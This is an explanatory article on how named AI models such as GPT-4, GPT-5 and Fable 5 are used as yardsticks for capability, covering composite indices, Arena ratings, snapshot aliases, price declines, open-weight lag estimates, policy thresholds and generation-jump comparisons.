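# Named AI Models as Reference Points for Measuring Capability

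## What it means to measure an AI model against a named one

People often describe how capable an AI model is by comparing it to a named model their readers already know. These are mostly large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The few that others are regularly measured against are called reference models. People use them in three main ways.

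A level claim is a statement that one model matches another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, put it in the class of Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic that was then the most advanced on general sale. Moonshot itself had claimed only that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. The evidence was the test results Moonshot published with the release, and Gordon first discussed what would follow if they held up. A few paragraphs later, Gordon dropped that condition and called K3 "a Mythos-level model", which compares it to a different model, Mythos 5. Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos 5 but lets only a small number of companies use Mythos 5 itself, which is reportedly the most capable model in existence at cyber-related tasks.

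A generation jump is the gain from one major version of a model family to the next, used as a unit of progress. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). How big a leap that means depends on which earlier leaps the listener has in mind. The research group Epoch AI made the comparison explicit for GPT-5 by setting its test score gains over GPT-4 beside GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.

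Epoch also maintains the most formal of the three, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Models that fix a scale in this way are called anchor models.

### Why people borrow a model as a yardstick

The obvious alternative to naming a model is to report benchmark scores, and people do that too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the result is usually a percentage. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A successor could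 gain at most two points on the mathematics and none on the cybersecurity, however much better it was. A benchmark that nearly every model fails is equally poor at ranking them.

Even in the middle of the range, percentages do not work as a unit of capability. Some benchmarks take only a small gain in ability to go most of the way from failure to success, while others take a much larger one, so a gain of ten percentage points can represent quite different amounts of progress on different tests. Nobody has found a unit for AI capability equivalent to the meter for length, and Epoch prefaced its comparison of GPT generations by acknowledging that no single objective measure of long-term improvement exists.

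A composite index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number, is an attempt to get around both problems. To produce the ECI, Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results it has collected, estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This lets Epoch compare AI models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. If GPT-4 shares some old benchmarks with a model from 2024, and that model shares newer ones with a model from 2026, the fit can place all three on one scale. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks.

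The fit does not determine a zero point or a step size, so Epoch AI has to choose them, and it acknowledges that a score means nothing on its own. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scores 158.55 in one of Epoch's published tables. The anchor models are GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this score puts GPT-5.4 Pro ahead of GPT-5 by a little over two fifths of the gap between them. A reader who remembers using those two models has some sense of how large that lead is.

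Head-to-head ratings don't require a list of right answers. On the website Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into ratings, which usually appear on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. Only the differences between ratings carry information, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged. So here too a rating needs a familiar model for comparison, and reporters supply one. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own announcement put K3 substantially ahead of Sol. Two models can be level by one measure and well apart by another, so a claim that they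 are level needs to specify the measure.

The last reason is that GPT-4 was unusually familiar. It led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which draws on an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch. The longest lead since, held by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. That is hardly long enough for the public to learn a model's name, let alone what it can do, which probably helps explain why people kept using GPT-4 as a yardstick long after better models had arrived.

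A well-known model also has a release date, so people can use it to describe a level of capability in terms of time. Gordon reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 arrived in July 2026, so its timing was news as well as its ability.

### What the name "GPT-4" covers

All of this assumes that the name refers to one thing. In the narrowest sense, GPT-4 is the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Software developers reach such models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the provider's computers. In the API, the March model was identified as gpt-4-0314, which is a snapshot, a fixed and dated version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* documentation, snapshots are meant to keep performance and behavior consistent.

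Developers could also request "gpt-4", an alias that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. The distinction confused some early users. In the 2023 thread *I got the GPT-4 API* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user with new access complained of getting only the frozen version, and quoted the documentation, under which "gpt-4" would receive updates and gpt-4-0314 would not. Another user replied that the snapshot *was* the newest version. Both had a point, since the alias and the snapshot then led to the same model. OpenAI later released a second snapshot, gpt-4-0613, dated 13 June 2023, and moved the alias to it. A researcher who tested "gpt-4" in the spring of 2023 and another who tested it that autumn could therefore report results for different models under the same name, and only tests can show how much the difference mattered.

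GPT-4 Turbo is a later model with its own snapshots and aliases. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* documentation, the alias gpt-4-turbo points to a snapshot of 9 April 2024. Another alias, gpt-4-turbo-preview, pointed to a snapshot called gpt-4-0125-preview, which is easy to mislabel as plain GPT-4 in a results table because its name doesn't include "turbo". OpenAI seems to have mixed up the two models itself. Its page for GPT-4 gives the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data end, as December 2023, although the newest snapshot on that page is from June 2023. The 2023 documentation gave the cutoff as September 2021, so the later date is probably Turbo's.

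Most people never used these identifiers. They selected GPT-4 in ChatGPT, where OpenAI decides which snapshot answers and adds its own instructions, tools and safety measures. OpenAI later let developers follow the product through "ChatGPT-4o", which it described as a pointer to whichever snapshot of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, ChatGPT was using at the time. With GPT-5, the product stopped being a single model. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, quotes OpenAI's description of a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request. Someone who judges "GPT-5" by ChatGPT's answers may therefore be judging the router's choice of model.

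In the widest sense, a named model stands for a whole generation. Almost 29 months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, during which OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) observes that OpenAI apparently thought none of them deserved the next number. The company therefore decides where a generation starts and ends by how it names its models, and the size of a jump depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-5 is a large advance over the GPT-4 of March 2023, but it scores less than three points higher on the ECI than o3-pro, which came out two months before it.

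### Effort settings

For many newer models, a measurement needs to specify the reasoning setting as well as the snapshot, because API users can set how much the model reasons before it answers. The same snapshot scores differently at different settings. More reasoning usually raises the score but takes more time and money.

GPT-5, for example, anchors the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 150, but Epoch has given two different settings for the model at that score. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the post on the forum LessWrong that launched the index, Epoch said it was GPT-5 on its medium setting. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the entry at 150.00 is labeled GPT-5 (high). Either the label or the anchor may have changed. Either way, a reader who wants to check a new model against "GPT-5 = 150" has two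 possible settings to run.

Indices differ in how they handle effort settings. Epoch publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark, so that value may combine results from more than one setting. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reworking of Epoch's index, treats each effort setting as a separate entry with its own scores and sets its scale relative to GPT-5 at medium effort. Separate entries are easier to interpret because each corresponds to something a person could run. Epoch's method gives a shorter list and shows how good each model is at its best, which is what most readers want to know.

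### How a reference point moves

A named model can shift as a reference point if its provider changes the model behind the name or withdraws it, or if the people who keep the scores re-estimate them.

The model behind a name routinely changes, and OpenAI still offers an alias for people who want this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026 to point to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying customers, and will keep updating it regularly. Comparisons with chat-latest in early November and in December therefore use different models under the same name. For serious use, the company recommends its GPT-6.2 models instead.

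Providers eventually retire nearly every model they keep on their own servers, meaning that they stop serving it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the original GPT-4 snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 snapshot, together with the alias "gpt-4", for 23 October. Retirement affects both ECI anchors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 28 October 2025 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, though it says that some customers may be able to arrange continued access to retired models. Kimi K3 is less likely to become unavailable, because Moonshot lets anyone download it and run it on rented hardware.

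When a model is retired, its old scores remain available, but producing new ones becomes impossible or nearly impossible. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes its own composite index, has a page titled *GPT-4 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The page lists GPT-4's score on the current version of the index, which combines nine evaluations, as "N/A" and notes that no public API exists. It suggests that visitors consider GPT-4.5 instead, but OpenAI shut that model down in July 2025.

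A score can change even when the model, its name and its test results all stay the same. Epoch fits the ECI to all its data together, so refitting it with a new model or benchmark can change the estimates for the others. o3-pro scores 148.75 in the table that labels the anchor GPT-5 (high) and 147.51 in the table that includes GPT-5.4 Pro, a shift well inside the uncertainty range that Epoch gives for either score. But o3, the model that o3-pro builds on, rose from 146.76 to 147.06, so the gap between the two fell from about two points to less than half a point. GPT-5 is at exactly 150.00 in both tables and has no uncertainty range, because Epoch chose that number and did not estimate it.

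Epoch has also said that it may revisit its calibration points as new models and benchmarks come in. Re-anchoring a scale, which means changing the model or the number that fixes it, could change every model's score in the index at once, including the scores of models that nobody can run any more.

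## How claims of "GPT-4 level" are made and tested

To check a claim that a model is "GPT-4 level", a reader needs to know which test the two models are supposed to match on and which snapshot of GPT-4 the writer meant. Writers vary widely in how fully they give these details.

### What stands behind a claim

In April 2025, one finding about prices reached the public in three forms. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the Stanford University institute's annual AI Index, reported that the price of using a model equivalent to GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, had fallen more than 280-fold. It defined "equivalent" as a score of 64.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. Jones (2025), in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, described the cost of "scoring just over 60% on the MMLU" without naming the model. Tech Brew (2025) wrote that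 "a GPT 3.5-level model" had become 280 times cheaper to run, without mentioning the test. Readers can check Jones's claim with a price list and a table of MMLU results, but to check Tech Brew's they would first have to find the Stanford report to learn what "level" meant.

A claim can be as vague about the reference model as about the test. GSFM's *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026), a note from an investment firm, discusses the price of matching "ChatGPT-4, released in November 2023". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo in November. Their scores differ widely on some tests. In the data behind Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the March model scores 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and Turbo scores 50%.

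Other claims are based on head-to-head votes. In December 2023 LMSYS, the group that then ran Arena, wrote in its *Chatbot Arena* update that two open-weight models (models anyone can download) were delivering "close to gpt-3.5 performance". They were rated 1105 and 1102, against 1112 for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A ten-point gap on this scale means the higher-rated model should win about 51% of votes, so "close" was fair. But a claim of GPT-4 level would have been ambiguous on the same leaderboard. LMSYS had just begun to rate GPT-4's two snapshots separately, and the older scored 1201 and the newer 1152. That gap was larger than the one between the newer snapshot and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

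A rating also needs a date, because it can change even when the model and its answers do not. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), which uses Arena data from March 2026, gives the March 2023 GPT-4 a rating of about 1,320. Two ratings are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the leaderboard. The chapter's most striking level claim, that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 "briefly matched" the top American model in February 2025, meets this condition. R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, which for voters is practically a tie.

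Composite indices back many of the newer claims. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, its own benchmark results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Willison also cited an outside measurement from Artificial Analysis, which had scored Kimi at 55 on its index, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Opus 5.5. The score combines ten evaluations, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists along with the index's version number, 4.3.2. Level claims are rarely better documented than this. But by early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 or 12 points because newer ones had come out, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Nobody can use the index to test a claim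 of GPT-4 level, because GPT-4 has no score on it.

### When two tests disagree

Whether a model counts as GPT-4 level can depend on the test. Claude 3 Haiku is a small, cheap model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In Epoch AI's data it ties with the March 2023 GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, at 33% each, and beats it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 77% to 67%. It is far behind GPT-4 on MMLU, at 71% to 86%, and slightly behind on Arena, at 1179 to 1186.

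On HumanEval, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 71%, which puts GPT-4's predecessor above GPT-4 level. Some of this odd result may come from combining scores from different testers, because Epoch took most scores from Artificial Analysis and filled the gaps from other sources, including developers' own reports. People who claim a model is "GPT-4 level" often do the same, comparing the new model's score with whatever number they can find for the old one.

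Measurement error also matters when the claim is a tie. Epoch compared 33 of its GPQA Diamond results with Artificial Analysis's results for the same models, and they differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, so Haiku's exact match with GPT-4 could easily have been a narrow miss. GPQA questions also have four answer options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. GPT-4's 33% is a low bar, and a small model can clear it while knowing much less than GPT-4 in general.

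### What a fixed level costs

People who study AI prices need an exact definition of "GPT-4 level" to know what capability a given price buys. Epoch's 2025 study shows how they define it.

Epoch tracked the price of GPT-4-level performance by using the March 2023 GPT-4's score on a benchmark as the threshold. On GPQA Diamond, that score was 33%. Providers charge per token, a fragment of a word, with separate rates for the text users send and the text the model writes. Epoch combined these into a single price by averaging them, giving the input rate three times the weight of the output rate. By this measure, the March GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. Epoch then went through the models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model that had met it. On GPQA Diamond, these were GPT-4 itself, GPT-4 Turbo at $15.00, Mistral Large at $6.00,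 Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50, Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 and, in December 2024, Phi 4 at $0.12.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price against the release date:

$$\log_{10} P = a - bt$$

Here $P$ is the price and $t$ is time in years, so the price falls by a factor of $10^b$ each year. In Epoch's fit, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA falls 40-fold a year. This is somewhat faster than the drop between the two end points, from $37.50 to $0.12 in 21 months, which is about 27-fold a year.

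Epoch ran the same procedure on six benchmarks with many reference models, dropping any case with fewer than four data points. The price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The rate varies widely even for a single snapshot, as the table shows for the March 2023 GPT-4 on four tests. Epoch stated the GPQA rate, and the other yearly rates are calculated from the fitted prices in its published data.

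| Test | Score of the March 2023 GPT-4 | Cheapest model at that level on 1 April 2024 | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | GPT-4 Turbo, $15.00 | about 16-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | Claude 3 Haiku, $0.50 | about 37-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Claude 3 Haiku, $0.50 | 40-fold |
| Arena | 1186 | Claude 3 Sonnet, $6.00 | about 76-fold |

On the same day, GPT-4 level cost $15.00, $6.00 or $0.50 per million tokens, depending on the test. Confusing the snapshots of GPT-4, as GSFM did, can distort the price just as much. On GPQA in April 2024, matching the March 2023 model cost $0.50, while the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 Turbo was GPT-4 Turbo itself, at $15.00.

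Tests differ in this way because cheap models do not improve evenly. Small models caught up with GPT-4 early on short coding problems and much later on MMLU, probably because MMLU rewards a large store of facts and small models have less room for them. The date on which the reference model set its score also matters. In Epoch's data, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA fell fastest, at a rate close to 900-fold a year. That rate is based on only four models, released within seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The yearly figure assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not last.

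The best-known figure for the price of GPT-4 level relies on a score that Epoch assumed rather than measured. Epoch had no GPQA result for the March 2023 snapshot, so it applied the June snapshot's score to both, since the two had performed similarly on many other benchmarks. That assumption may well be right.

The Stanford figure is simpler because it compares only two prices: $20.00 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B offered at least GPT-3.5's score on MMLU. Stanford HAI described the interval as "approximately 18 months", but its own dates are 23 months apart. The price fell about 19-fold a year over 23 months; over 18 months, the rate would have been about 43-fold a year. The cheaper model was also better, scoring 75% on MMLU in Epoch's data, compared with 64.8% for GPT-3.5.

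Estimates of how fast prices fall depend heavily on whether the capability level is held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices by market tier and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Both declines are less than twofold a year, compared with Epoch's median of 50-fold. The two results don't conflict, because Du's method tracks what customers pay in each tier regardless of capability, and an economy model in 2026 does far more than one in 2023.

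The price per token is also an incomplete guide to cost, since some models use many more tokens to reach the same answer. Epoch left out reasoning models for this reason. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs and argued that much of the recent progress on benchmarks had been possible only with costlier models. The paper also cites another group's estimates that the cost of a correct answer has fallen 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024, a more than sevenfold difference between two mathematics tests.

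### "Months behind"

Analysts can date a capability level instead of pricing it. The claim that a model is three months behind the leading models means that it has reached a level they reached three months earlier. People mostly use phrases like this to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, which users can access only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and proprietary models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a companion to the company's main index that keeps one scale over time. For each major open-weight model, the lag is the number of days between when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high and when the open-weight model's developer published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 64 days behind Claude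 Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December.

A lag counted up to the present also grows with each day that passes. By 3 December Kimi's lag had reached 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed. EconoTimes used the larger number in a headline saying Kimi had reached an American model's level "Within 93 Days". By Raschka's count, it took 64 days to publish weights at that level. The figure is 52 days if the count ends on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model.

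Raschka's method can also test claims made in the press. Gordon placed Kimi K3 in the class of Fable 5, but by Raschka's measure K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Fable 5 dates from 9 June, so if K3's weights came out in July, when Moonshot launched it, the lag suggests that K3 was below Fable 5's level on this index and closer to an older model from the spring. DeepSeek-R1, which had nearly tied with o1 on Arena, was 130 days behind by the same measure. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, about that long before.

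Using the ECI, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, which it likened to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, "similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5". Epoch AI has since re-estimated its scores, and a table it published in 2026 puts o3 only 2.9 points below GPT-5. A reader who used that table to interpret the earlier comparison would picture a gap less than half as wide as Epoch AI meant.

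The lag in months can also change while the gap in points stays the same. Epoch's 2026 figures imply that the leading closed models were gaining roughly two points a month, which makes an 8-point gap a lag of about four months. If they had gained one point a month, the same gap would have been a lag of eight months. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that open-weight models are catching up or that the leading models are improving faster.

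The choice of test matters here as much as it does for prices. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart built on Artificial Analysis' main index, treats the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as equal to GPT-5.4 and so puts it 3.4 months behind. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 3.5 points below GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's score nearly seven months before GLM-5.2 came out. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.2 includes GPT-5.4's score, so the best estimates disagree, but the chart isn't proven wrong.

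*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis objected to judging every year by one set of benchmarks, and measured each era with the tests that mattered at the time. This avoids using tests that are much too hard or too easy for the models being compared, but the results are harder to compare across years than Raschka's, which use a single scale.

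### Named models as lines in policy

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI developers to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not agree quickly.

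An outsider could not have checked whether a developer had crossed the line of "more powerful than GPT-4", because the letter gave no measure of "more powerful". The letter also aimed to stop such models from being trained, so there would have been no model to test. An inspector would have needed something visible in advance, such as the amount of computing power a developer planned to use, and OpenAI had not published how much it had used for GPT-4. The letter mentioned computing power just before its demand, when it quoted OpenAI's suggestion that developers might agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Still, the phrase worked politically, because everyone could see that it meant the next generation of models and left existing products alone.

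The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses a reference model much more carefully. The European Commission released the Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, lets a developer claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. A developer that can show this need not publish summaries of its safety documents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and can avoid hiring independent outside evaluators, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

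A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model in depth, a condition the Code treats as met for the developer's own models. OpenAI could therefore in principle name GPT-4, but a competitor without access to GPT-4's inner workings could not.

The new model then has to meet several conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. The model's scores on up-to-date benchmarks of general and risk-related abilities must all be lower than the reference model's or equal to them "within a negligible margin of error". No other known difference may materially raise the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, but must leave a wide safety margin where its measurements are uncertain.

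An advertiser needs only one test on which a model reaches GPT-4's score, but under the Code, clearly exceeding the reference model on one test can be enough to defeat the claim. If HumanEval were among the tests, Claude 3 Haiku would fail the comparison with GPT-4 because its programming score is higher, even though it scores far lower on MMLU. For these comparisons, the Code defines "model" as a single version, so the reference is a specific snapshot. If a reference model loses its standing, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

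A third party could only partly determine whether a developer had kept to the rule. An outside tester could run the benchmarks while both models remained available. But the appendix does not name the benchmarks or specify how large a negligible margin is, and the other conditions depend on what the developer knows about its own models. The EU's AI Office, which receives developers' safety reports, is much better placed to judge than a member of the public.

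A numerical threshold would be easier to check than a comparison to a named model, but it can also become outdated. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, although the rule was meant for only the few most advanced.

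### For and against the shorthand

The best argument for "GPT-4 level" is that it works when the differences between models are large. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, beat the March 2023 GPT-4 by 29 percentage points on GPQA and by 172 points on Arena, and scored slightly higher on MMLU. It can be called better than GPT-4 without qualification, and that description was more informative than any of those scores to someone who had used GPT-4 every day. A benchmark score covers one kind of task, while people who know a model have a sense of how it does on many, including how often it makes things up and how well it writes.

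Newer models are less distinct reference points than GPT-4, which had no close rival for about a year. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, according to Stanford HAI, which means that the top one should beat the fourth in about 53% of votes. A claim that a model matches one of them gives little information about how it compares with the other three. Stanford HAI also called comparisons between individual models unreliable, because developers use nonstandard prompts and outside testers sometimes get lower scores than the developers reported.

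Writers can still use the familiar model name. Stanford HAI's 2025 sentence on prices named GPT-3.5 but also gave the test, the score and both dates, so readers can work out that the period it described as 18 months was actually 23.

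## Comparing one model generation's gain with the next

A forecaster who predicts "another jump like GPT-3 to GPT-4" expects readers to know roughly how large an improvement that would be. A generation jump works as a unit of measurement only if successive jumps are about the same size, or if someone can say how much bigger one was than another.

### Counting in factors of ten

The usage made most sense when each new version number meant a much larger training run. Epoch AI puts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3 and $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, or 68 times as much.

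Forecasters in 2024 built on this pattern. In *Situational Awareness*, a June essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another half. With further gains from letting models use tools and reason at length, he expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. Two months later, Epoch researchers concluded that developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and they also compared that increase to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

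Compute grew at about the expected pace for a while. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. At half an order of magnitude a year, a model released then should have used about 10 times GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much. Yet OpenAI raised the version number by only half for this model. GPT-5, a full number above GPT-4, used about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, three times GPT-4's total and roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so these ratios could be well off, but the figure would have to be too low by a factor of six for GPT-5 to have used as much compute as GPT-4.5.

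GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5 but scores higher on the ECI, at 150 compared with 137.6, because it was a reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scores two points higher than GPT-4.5, though Epoch estimates that it used less than 1% of the training compute. Aschenbrenner's forecast allowed for gains of this kind, so these scores don't contradict it. But the size of the training run alone is no longer enough to work out how large a jump was.

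### Epoch's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5

When GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI compared its gain over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. For each period, Epoch chose benchmarks that were widely cited at the time, favoring those on which the earlier model had struggled. It took scores from its own database, release announcements and public leaderboards, and subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's, a method it called naive. It found dramatic gains both times.

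GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86%, a gain of 42 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% and GPT-5 about 86% by OpenAI's launch figures, a gain of 53 points. These numbers don't show that GPT-5 was the larger advance, because they come from different exams. Even on one exam, as Epoch pointed out, going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%, though both are gains of 5 points.

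Epoch's way of choosing benchmarks also makes large gains likely. A test on which the older model did badly leaves plenty of room for improvement, and tests usually become popular because they distinguish between the models of their day. Almost any two successive generations compared this way would show an impressive gain. The choice is reasonable for Epoch's purpose, which was to capture how much progress people perceived, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two jumps was larger.

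Using the same tests for all three models would be worse, because most tests on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level were saturated by the time GPT-5 arrived. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Even with a perfect score on MMLU, GPT-5 could have beaten GPT-4 by only 14 points, a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.

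### The time-horizon ratios

One measure does span all three models. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do the same task. Epoch AI reported that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. In METR's estimates at the time, the horizons were about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5.

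GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 looks larger by this measure than GPT-5's gain over GPT-4, but it also took longer. The horizon grew 36-fold, or 5.2 doublings, in the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It therefore doubled about every six and a half months before GPT-4 and slightly faster after it. Epoch found both ratios consistent with METR's long-term trend.

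The ratios are also uncertain. GPT-4 appears in both, as the end of one jump and the start of the next, so any error in its horizon makes one ratio too big and the other too small. METR re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 using a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's went up while those of early GPT-4 models went down. If GPT-5's horizon rose by half and GPT-4's fell by a quarter, the 25-fold ratio would become 50-fold and the 36-fold ratio would shrink to 27-fold, reversing their order. GPT-3's horizon is uncertain too, because tasks that take a person nine seconds have little in common with the software projects on which METR tests recent models.

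### A lower bound that may not be one

Epoch AI's comparison also had to use later versions of GPT-4 on three benchmarks, because nobody had run the original March 2023 snapshot on them. Epoch chose the earliest version that had a score. For GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, this was the June 2023 snapshot. For Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, it was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Epoch described the resulting gains as "a loose lower bound" on the distance from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5, because a later version should be at least as good as the original.

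Calling the gain a lower bound is probably right for GPT-4 Turbo but doubtful for the June snapshot. Epoch AI gives the June version a lower ECI than the March one, 121.9 against 126.2, and Arena voters also preferred the March version. If the March version was better at science and mathematics, the gain measured from June would be too large, not a lower bound. But the uncertainty ranges of the two ECI scores overlap, so the March version may have been no better. The measured gain on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 could therefore be too large or too small.

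The choice of snapshot also affects the size of the overall jump. GPT-5 is 24 ECI points above the March GPT-4 and 28 above the June one. That four-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and o3-pro, OpenAI's best previous model.

### Measuring from the last number or from the last model

The ECI scores of the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not rise steadily. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored less than three points above GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-mini (136.6) that September and o1 (142.7) that December. GPT-4.5 followed two months later and scored five points below o1. In April 2025, o3 reached 147.1. The leading score across all companies rose by about four points in the first 18 months after GPT-4 and by 20 in the 11 months before GPT-5. Using "GPT-4 to GPT-5" as a unit of progress therefore averages a slow period with a fast one.

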